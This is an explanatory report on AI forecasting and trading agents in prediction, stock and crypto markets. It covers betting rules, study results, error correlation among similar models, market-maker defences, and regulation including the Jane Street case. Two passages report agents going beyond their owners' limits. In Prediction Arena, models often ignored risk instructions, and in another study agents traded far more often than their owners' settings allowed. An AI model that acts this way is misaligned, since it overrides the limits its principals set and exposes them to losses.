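The part in square brackets is the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so it is positive on average if the forecaster is more accurate. The last part is the squared disagreement, which is never negative.

Betting the same amount every time can waste a good forecaster's advantage. For example, a forecaster might face ten contracts that each cost 50 cents. It correctly puts one of them at 90%, and puts the other nine at 51% when their true chance is 40%. Its forecasts are more accurate than the prices overall. If it buys ten of each contract, on average it makes $4 on the first and loses $1 on each of the others, for a total loss of $5. If it buys 40 of the first and one of each of the others, as the proportional rule requires, it makes $15.10 on average.

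A forecaster can also be less accurate than the price and still make money. If the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the forecast is 90%, the price is closer to the truth, but buying is still profitable on average. In the formula, the disagreement between the forecast and the price outweighs the difference in their accuracy.

Betting in proportion to the disagreement with the market price is dangerous when large disagreements are usually the forecaster's mistakes. Wang and colleagues replayed 58 Polymarket bets from an agent, using the same forecasts with different betting rules. Equal stakes lost 10.7%, while stakes proportional to the disagreement lost 55.5%. A fuller system rejected bets with outdated prices, low confidence or too little money on offer, and made larger bets on the rest. It gained 15.9%, or $131, on 42 bets. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than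 the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, so this result does not contradict Gu and colleagues' proof. With so few bets, the gain could easily be luck.

### Results on prediction markets

Gu and colleagues tested their rules on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Three models were significantly more accurate than the market prices. The returns below are per dollar spent under the proportional rule.

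| Model | Accuracy compared with the price | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Better | 38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Better | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Better | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, two sets of instructions | Worse | 16.8% and 7.3% |

Most of the 18 models lost money. The betting rule also made a large difference. The *Kelly criterion*, which sets stakes to make money grow as fast as possible if every forecast is exactly right, lost nearly everything when used with Gemini's forecasts.

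The simulation included the gap between buying and selling prices but assumed that bets would not move the price. To test the method with real money, Gu and colleagues gave an agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The agent used Gemini 3, an older model than the three in the table that beat the price, and finished with $360.67. Only 236 of its 396 orders found a counterparty, and it paid $26.31 in fees. Its return was 80%, but only 24.2% without the three best and three worst trades. The method can therefore make money after real trading costs at a very small scale. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, which benefits when people believe that skilled traders can make money there.

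Wang and colleagues report a very different result from an earlier experiment, *Prediction Arena*, which gave each of six leading models $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. The models chose their own bet sizes and often ignored instructions about risk, whereas Gu and colleagues' agent set its bet sizes with a fixed formula and avoided types of market where AI models forecast poorly. Those differences may explain the different results, but the two experiments also used different models, dates and amounts of money.

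### Results with shares and cryptocurrencies

Share prices are harder to beat, because many professionals already study the same information. Investors usually divide a return into *beta*, which comes from holding the market as a whole, and *alpha*, the part that skill might explain. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six AI models in simulations of the US share market in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Each agent chose among 56 large companies once a week, using prices and news available at the time.

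None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to common investment styles, such as buying recent winners, accounted for 78% of the return in the typical run. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, and the agents' trades did about as well as random picks from the same industry. In 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and 42% after most of the recovery.

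These simulations can easily overstate how well an agent trades. A simple rule that traded on company news earned 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched news to prices by date, because it could trade on news that came out after the market had closed. With the correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade. AI models may also have memorized past price movements. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly identified whether a share had risen or fallen in 75% of the periods in 2022 that Wang asked about.

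The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. None was its company's strongest, and a single run could detect only an alpha of around 14% a year or more. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary models do not become skilled investors when given prices and headlines, but it provides little evidence about stronger models with better research tools.

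Higher returns can also have nothing to do with the AI model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system whose simulated-money account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The system was designed to use advice from Claude Haiku 4.5, but throughout that period the account used none and followed fixed rules for buying ten stocks that had recently risen. The account was also much riskier than the fund, since at one point it had fallen 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund.

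Jia and colleagues later simulated the system with and without the model's advice, and the results were similar. In one version, the model set the cash holding, which was 5% on nearly every date. Always holding 5% without a model produced about the same return.

The largest record of AI agents trading comes from Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, who ran two groups of agents for their customers. In February and March 2026, the first group used the open model Qwen3-235B to trade meme coins with real money from 3,505 accounts. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. Fees were 2.3% per trade, or about 4.5% to buy and then sell, so trades based on many good forecasts would still have lost money.

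The second group traded perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's prices from June to August, mostly with simulated money and a newer Qwen model. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of small human traders. Over a week, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the humans. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may not be typical. But the simulation left out some trading costs, so the agents would probably have done worse with real money.

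Many of the agents' losses came from managing their positions poorly. They typically borrowed enough to multiply their gains and losses fivefold, however volatile the market was. In 43% of trades, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but about half of those trades still lost money.

Barton and colleagues also gave several leading models 416 situations from the records and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. A stronger model may therefore add little when agents trade over a few hours, since there may be little to predict in that time. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, so their results may underestimate what current agents can do with longer-term forecasts.

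### Large profits and their limits

Some developers report much better results. In July 2026, Scott Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten a founder who said that an AI agent had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which means doubling the money about every two weeks. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's overall movement, although Alexander noted that this could be luck. Founders whose agents lost money have less reason to talk about them, so these accounts may show what is possible, but they are a poor guide to typical results.

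The first founder did not expect to repeat the result. The agent had already made the easiest profits on Kalshi, and rivals with similar agents were starting to compete for the rest. Repeating it would have turned $2 million into more than $100 billion, over four times the combined amount traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026.

This limits the strategy's *capacity*, the most money it can earn before its own trading removes the mispricing or it runs out of willing counterparties. Alexander explains that a skilled human might need several hours to find a mispriced market and work out a bet, and could then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI agent can do this in hundreds of markets a week. If each market yields $1,000, making $2 million in seven months takes 2,000 markets, or nine or ten a day.

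Percentage returns on small accounts are therefore a poor guide to future profits. A trader with $35 or $200 is short of money and can reinvest every gain, but a trader with $2 million is limited by how many people will take the other side. Kyle's model implies the same, since an insider's profit in it depends on the amount of uninformed trading.

### When stronger agents trade with weaker ones

If AI agents trade with one another, people with weaker agents may lose money without realising it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, made offers and agreed on prices without human involvement. The employees exchanged the actual goods for one version of the market, in which the agents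 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran the market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and nobody knew which model they had.

| Measure | Advantage of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
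| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

These gaps are large, since the average item sold for about $20. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so the choice of model mattered more than the requested negotiating style.

The people with weaker agents mostly did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, but chance alone would often produce a split that uneven. The survey was too small to rule out that some people sensed a difference, but participants did not see it clearly, even after seeing the results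 of all four runs side by side.

Project Deal differs from a betting market because both sides can gain from a sale. A buyer who pays $3 too much for a lamp may still be glad to have it, whereas a bettor facing a better predictor loses on average. Bettors also eventually see whether they won, but even they can need thousands of bets to detect a small disadvantage, as the earlier calculations showed. A customer whose agent is slightly worse than its rivals may therefore keep using it for a long time.

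### Agents for ordinary customers

Ordinary investors can already use automated agents on prediction markets. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public added them in September. A customer describes a strategy, and the app's AI turns it into fixed rules, such as buying a contract when its odds reach a certain level or selling a share when a Federal Reserve rate cut becomes less likely. The customer has to approve the rules, and the agent cannot trade outside them.

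This design should avoid a problem that Barton and colleagues found in their second group of agents, which often traded far more frequently than their owners' settings specified because the owners' written instructions overrode the settings. AI agents can follow a simple rule reliably. In Wang's experiments, a single instruction to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut the share of one agent's money held in stocks by 30 percentage points on average. But an agent that follows a fixed rule forecasts no better than the rule does. Unless Public's customers have good forecasts of their own, their agents will mostly add to the uninformed trading that better predictors profit from.

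## Deploying strong AI predictors in markets

A company with a strong forecasting agent can run thousands of copies of it or rent it to thousands of customers. Those customers would compete for the same profits, which would change what the agent earns and how its counterparties can respond.

### Many traders with the same forecast

Kyle's model covers this case too. A lone insider holds back, because every extra share it buys raises the price of all the shares it is buying. When *N* traders know the same value *v*, most of the price increase that each one causes falls on its rivals, so each holds back less. In the earlier notation, each of them buys

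*x* = (*v* − *p*₀) ÷ ((*N* + 1)λ),

and together they close *N*/(*N* + 1) of the gap between the price and the value. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the traders' average joint profit as

σ_vσ_u√*N* ÷ (*N* + 1).

The table uses the earlier example, in which σ_v is $2 and σ_u is 10,000 shares.

| Identical traders | Joint profit as a share of σ_vσ_u | Joint profit | Profit of each | Share of the information in the price |
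|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.30 | $6,000 | $667 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.10 | $1,980 | $20 | 99% |

Noise traders gain most from the competition, because their average loss equals the informed traders' joint profit. People who use the price to make decisions also gain, since it is more accurate. Market makers break even in every row, and the agents' owners are worse off.

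A firm that ran all 100 copies could have them trade as one and keep the $10,000. The copies would not raise its profit in any single market, but they could cover more markets. If 100 separate owners agreed to limit their trading in the same way, each would earn $100 instead of $20, but each would be tempted to buy more than its share. Colluding can also earn less than competing. Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev (2025) show that one competing trader can expect to earn more than a whole colluding group when traders are unsure enough about how much uninformed trading there will be.

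The cost of research determines how many traders join. If the forecast costs $1,000 to produce, the example has room for six traders, and the noise traders lose about $7,000. If it costs $8, which is what FutureSearch's system spent on its estimate about colds, there is room for 183 traders, and the noise traders lose about $1,470.

Several traders with the same forecast also reveal it faster than a lone trader would. In Kyle's model, a lone insider spreads its trades over the whole day. Holden and Subrahmanyam showed in 1992 that several insiders with identical information reveal all of it almost at once if they can trade often enough, as Vives (2009) recounts in *Information and Learning in Markets*. Traders with different information may instead wait, each hoping to learn from the others' trades.

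### Where the model's assumptions fail

In Kyle's model, market makers see the total of all orders before they set a price, but on most exchanges they have already posted their offers when the agents arrive. If a market maker offers 1,000 contracts at 51 cents and every copy of an agent correctly values them at 65, the market maker loses $140 on average, whether one copy or a hundred try to buy. Competition between the copies would help the market maker only in a batch auction.

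Noise traders in Kyle's model keep trading however much they lose, but real customers who face a wide spread may give up before the price improves.

The model also assumes that the traders' information is perfect. Dridi and Germain let each trader make an independent error, and found that with four or more traders, moderate errors raise each trader's profit because traders who disagree compete less fiercely. If each estimate's error has the same variance as the asset's value, nine traders would jointly earn about $7,070 in the example, compared with $6,000 for nine perfect forecasters. A hundred would jointly earn about $2,750 instead of $1,980. Owners of agents would therefore prefer their agents to make different errors, but agents built on similar models may make similar ones.

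### Do similar agents make the same mistakes?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested this in markets whose only traders were AI agents. Ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded on questions that each asked them to choose between a true answer and a false one. Hanson's scoring rule set the prices. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, where 1 would mean that they were always wrong together. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation ρ, they are worth about

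*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents were therefore worth about 1.4, and even a million would be worth less than 1.5. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, and a single agent working alone did so 70.2% of the time.

Agents built on different companies' models had an error correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to *preference optimization*, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In a 70B model, this stage raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1% and the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. However, the models were all fairly small, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which models may share because they learned from the same texts. The agents did not research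 or forecast real events, so the exact figures may not apply to trading.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large companies between February and November. When all three gave a Buy or Sell call on the same share, they all recommended buying about 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, making the three equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. The correlation is partly a result of how Zhang scored the calls. When all three models recommend buying, they are all right or all wrong, so the figure measures shared optimism more than shared reasoning. Zhang also left out days on which a model advised holding.

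More capable models may make more similar trading choices. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading situations and measured how similar their choices were after allowing for the gap between price and value. Pairs of more capable models chose more alike, and whether the two came from the same company made no significant difference.

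Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market. Replacing random traders with AI ones brought the price closer to the asset's true value, as Kyle's model predicts. But when every agent read the same commentary claiming the true value was 25–30% lower than the figure they had been given, the price's average error rose to five to seven times the baseline with only AI agents trading. The simulated market maker charged a fixed spread, so the experiment leaves out the defences a real market maker would use.

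Owners may also get less variety than they expect from mixing models. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with three families of models and added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to a company announcement without changing its facts. This changed which families chose to trade, so the orders did not reflect the mix of models in the market.

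In Federal Reserve experiments, AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). Agents can ignore one another and still make the same mistake, so this result doesn't contradict the other findings. The survey found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

### How a shared mistake can look like information

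A market maker learns from orders partly by counting them. In the earlier market for a $1 contract, half the traders were better predictors, whose independent estimates were each right 90% of the time. Four more purchases than sales moved the price from 50 cents to about 97 cents.

If the better predictors are all copies of one agent, four extra purchases suggest only that this one agent's estimate is favorable, and the contract is worth about 89 cents. A market maker who believes the estimates are independent still charges 97 cents, so uninformed buyers overpay by 8 cents. The event fails to happen about 11% of the time, although the price implies 3%.

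An agent that compares the price with its own 90% forecast will stop buying above 90 cents, which limits the damage. An agent that simply outputs "Buy", like the models in Zhang's study, may keep buying at higher prices. A trader who knows that the buyers are copies of the same model can profit by selling to them or to the people who follow them.

A bookmaker faces a similar problem when it judges its customers. If 500 customers use the same agent and each bets on the same ten games, the bookmaker has 5,000 bets but only ten results, so it can learn almost nothing from the customers' profits about whether the agent is skilled.

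### Which defences still work

The historical responses mostly dealt with one skilled person or a few fast firms. The table shows how well each response would work against an agent whose advantage is reasoning.

| Response | Works against a single agent? | Needs to recognise the customer? | If many customers use the same agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider spreads | Yes | No | Early customers pay more, but the price corrects sooner |
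| Stake limits and closed accounts | Yes | Yes | Ordinary customers lose access too |
| Last look | Rarely | No | Can stop late copies, because the first ones have moved the price |
| Worse prices for clients with good records | Yes | Yes | All of a broker's customers may get worse prices |
| Speed bumps | No | No | Can help once the copies' trades move prices elsewhere |
| Batch auctions | No | No | Copies bid against each other, so makers lose less |
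| Learning from the customer's trades | Yes | Usually | Less necessary, since the counterparty can use the agent too |

The Hong Kong Jockey Club could not copy Bill Benter's skill at predicting horse races, but a bookmaker can consult the same AI model as its customers before it sets its odds. The customers then have no advantage unless they have better data, better software around the model, or a private model of their own.

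The bookmaker can also spread the cost of a forecast over all the bets it takes on an event. At a 5% margin, an $8 forecast makes sense for an event that attracts $10,000 of bets, which earns the bookmaker $500, but not for one that attracts $100, which earns it $5. Agents would therefore find most mispriced odds in small markets, where they could not win much.

### Exclusion or absorption

Bookmakers have good reason to exclude strong agents, because limiting a winner's bets costs them much less than offering everyone worse odds. In the earlier example, ordinary customers staked £1 million a month, and the bookmaker kept £40,000 after its losses to skilled customers. If the ordinary customers handed 40% of their betting to agents that made a 5% profit on the amount staked, the bookmaker's profit would fall to zero. Long before then, it would have to restrict many customers who had previously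 given it no reason to.

An agent's counterparties also have little to lose by acting on weak evidence, which may partly explain why British bookmakers restrict so many accounts that lose money. If a bookmaker linked an agent's users through their matching bets, it could limit all of them at once.

AI agents could instead become an accepted part of markets, as high-frequency traders did. Exchanges sold fast firms better connections, some of those firms became market makers, and in London their races to trade first cost other investors only about half a basis point. AI agents might also become market makers, like most of the successful traders on Polymarket. Competition between copies of an agent would then reduce uninformed traders' losses, as in Kyle's model.

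There may also be a limit to forecasting accuracy that lets other traders still win some bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* guesses that when a market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. If the AI's probabilities are accurate and it disagrees with the market by a similar amount each time, it would choose the right side about 64% to 74% of the time.

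In the earlier model, where uninformed customers leave as the spread widens, the market would stay open at the lower figure however many agents there were. At the higher figure, it would close with more than 40 agents for every 100 uninformed traders, which is possible when agents are cheap to copy. The guess is based on rough comparisons with chess, sport and the best human teams, so it cannot settle the question.

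The comparison with high-frequency trading is strongest for exchanges, which charge fees and don't lose money when a trader wins. It is weak for bookmakers, which have never willingly accepted winning bettors, apart from a few like Pinnacle. Firms that take the other side of a bet and know their customers will therefore most likely exclude strong agents, while exchanges admit them. Exchanges would still have to protect their losing customers, as New York's racetracks did by restricting late computer betting.

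### Identifying agents

Existing rules leave much open to interpretation. The brokerage Public confines its agents to rules that the customer has approved, but FanDuel's terms do not mention software. Under the New York Racing Association's threshold of six bets per second, an agent that thought for ten minutes and placed one bet would count as an ordinary customer.

Financial regulators have focused on identifying algorithms. Since 2018, European Union law has required exchanges to be able to tell which orders came from algorithms. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India announced that exchanges would tag orders that small investors' algorithms send through brokers' software connections. Neither rule covers a customer who asks an AI model for a forecast and places the order by hand, although trading with that customer may cost a market maker as much as trading with an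 algorithm.

Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets track how alike their traders are, and consider making traders disclose which model they use. Disclosure would help a market maker count 1,000 orders from one model as a single opinion. It would also let a bookmaker or dealer reject everyone who used a strong model.

Vives describes a 2001 model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which an insider must disclose each trade before making the next one. The insider adds random trades to disguise its information, but still earns less than it would without disclosure. Vives's formulas imply that for an insider who trades continually through the day, disclosure halves both its profit and the effect of each order on the price. Uninformed traders would therefore lose half as much.

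Like Polymarket's public trades, disclosure reduces the reward for research and lets a trader mislead followers. Vives cites a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which even an insider with no information can profit by misleading them.

### A duty to serve

A law could instead require bookmakers and other firms to accept any customer's bets, up to some amount. Kaunitz and colleagues' complaint about "bait" advertising is one argument for such a law. Exclusion would also favour large firms, which can trade on exchanges or negotiate with dealers, over an individual with a good agent and a betting account. The law would also give some protection to customers whom a bookmaker limits by mistake.

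The main argument against a minimum-bet rule like Australia's is Gouker's claim that ordinary customers would get worse odds. This argument is stronger if many customers use the same agent. In the earlier example, a $250 bet by one customer with a 5% edge cost the bookmaker $12.50 on average. A thousand customers using the same agent would cost it $12,500 on average and could win $1 million from it in a single race. Such a rule would need to limit the total that a bookmaker must accept on each outcome, and the first customers to bet would use up that limit.

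Some markets already impose a different form of duty to serve. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes that designated market makers must quote prices continuously so that others can always trade. They can set the spread within limits, and exchanges often compensate them. A bookmaker required to accept bets without compensation would be in a worse position.

### Jane Street and the suspicion that follows large profits

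An agent that overcomes these obstacles may still have to show that it predicted prices rather than manipulated them. Jane Street, an American trading firm, made $4.3 billion trading in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). The news site LatestLY reports that the inquiry into the firm by SEBI, India's securities regulator, followed press coverage in April 2024 of a legal dispute over the firm's Indian strategies.

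In an order on 3 July 2025, SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The payoff of options on the index depends on its level when they expire. Kansal (2025), in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, writes that the order covered 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 and alleged that the firm's trades distorted the index to benefit its very large options positions. On 17 January 2024, for example, the firm allegedly bought about 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the index's shares and futures in the first half of the day and sold aggressively later. A trader who pushes an index up this way can sell options at inflated prices, or cheaply buy options that pay if the index falls, and profit when it drops back.

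SEBI temporarily barred Jane Street from trading and ordered it to give up 48.4 billion rupees in alleged unlawful gains, then about $570 million. The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025) puts the firm's total profit from index options over the period at about 433 billion rupees, so the alleged unlawful gains were about 11% of the total.

Jane Street denies market manipulation. Its lawyer argued that the shares rose when the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also claimed that surveillance by India's National Stock Exchange had found no wrongdoing (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI, India's market regulator, replied that the firm has enough material to defend itself and should explain its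 trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

No court has decided whether SEBI or Jane Street is right. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October the Securities Appellate Tribunal reserved its decision on whether the firm may see more of SEBI's records, and that SEBI described the case as still under investigation. SEBI lifted the trading ban after Jane Street deposited the money in escrow, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by early October. The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that SEBI brought a similar case against two related Indian firms in September.

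An allegation of market manipulation concerns moving prices, not predicting them, but a regulator who sees only profits and trades may struggle to tell the two apart. Copies of an agent make this harder. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) argues that genuine orders from many AI agents can match patterns that existing rules treat as manipulation, such as a burst of buying that starts a trend. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that none of the academic trading systems it rated had the controls that market rules require.

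An agent's owner could record each forecast, its reasons and the market price before the agent trades. If the agent bought at 51 cents because it had estimated the contract's value at 65, that record would be evidence that it traded on its forecast. The evidence would be weaker if the agent also held a much larger position that its own purchases made more valuable.
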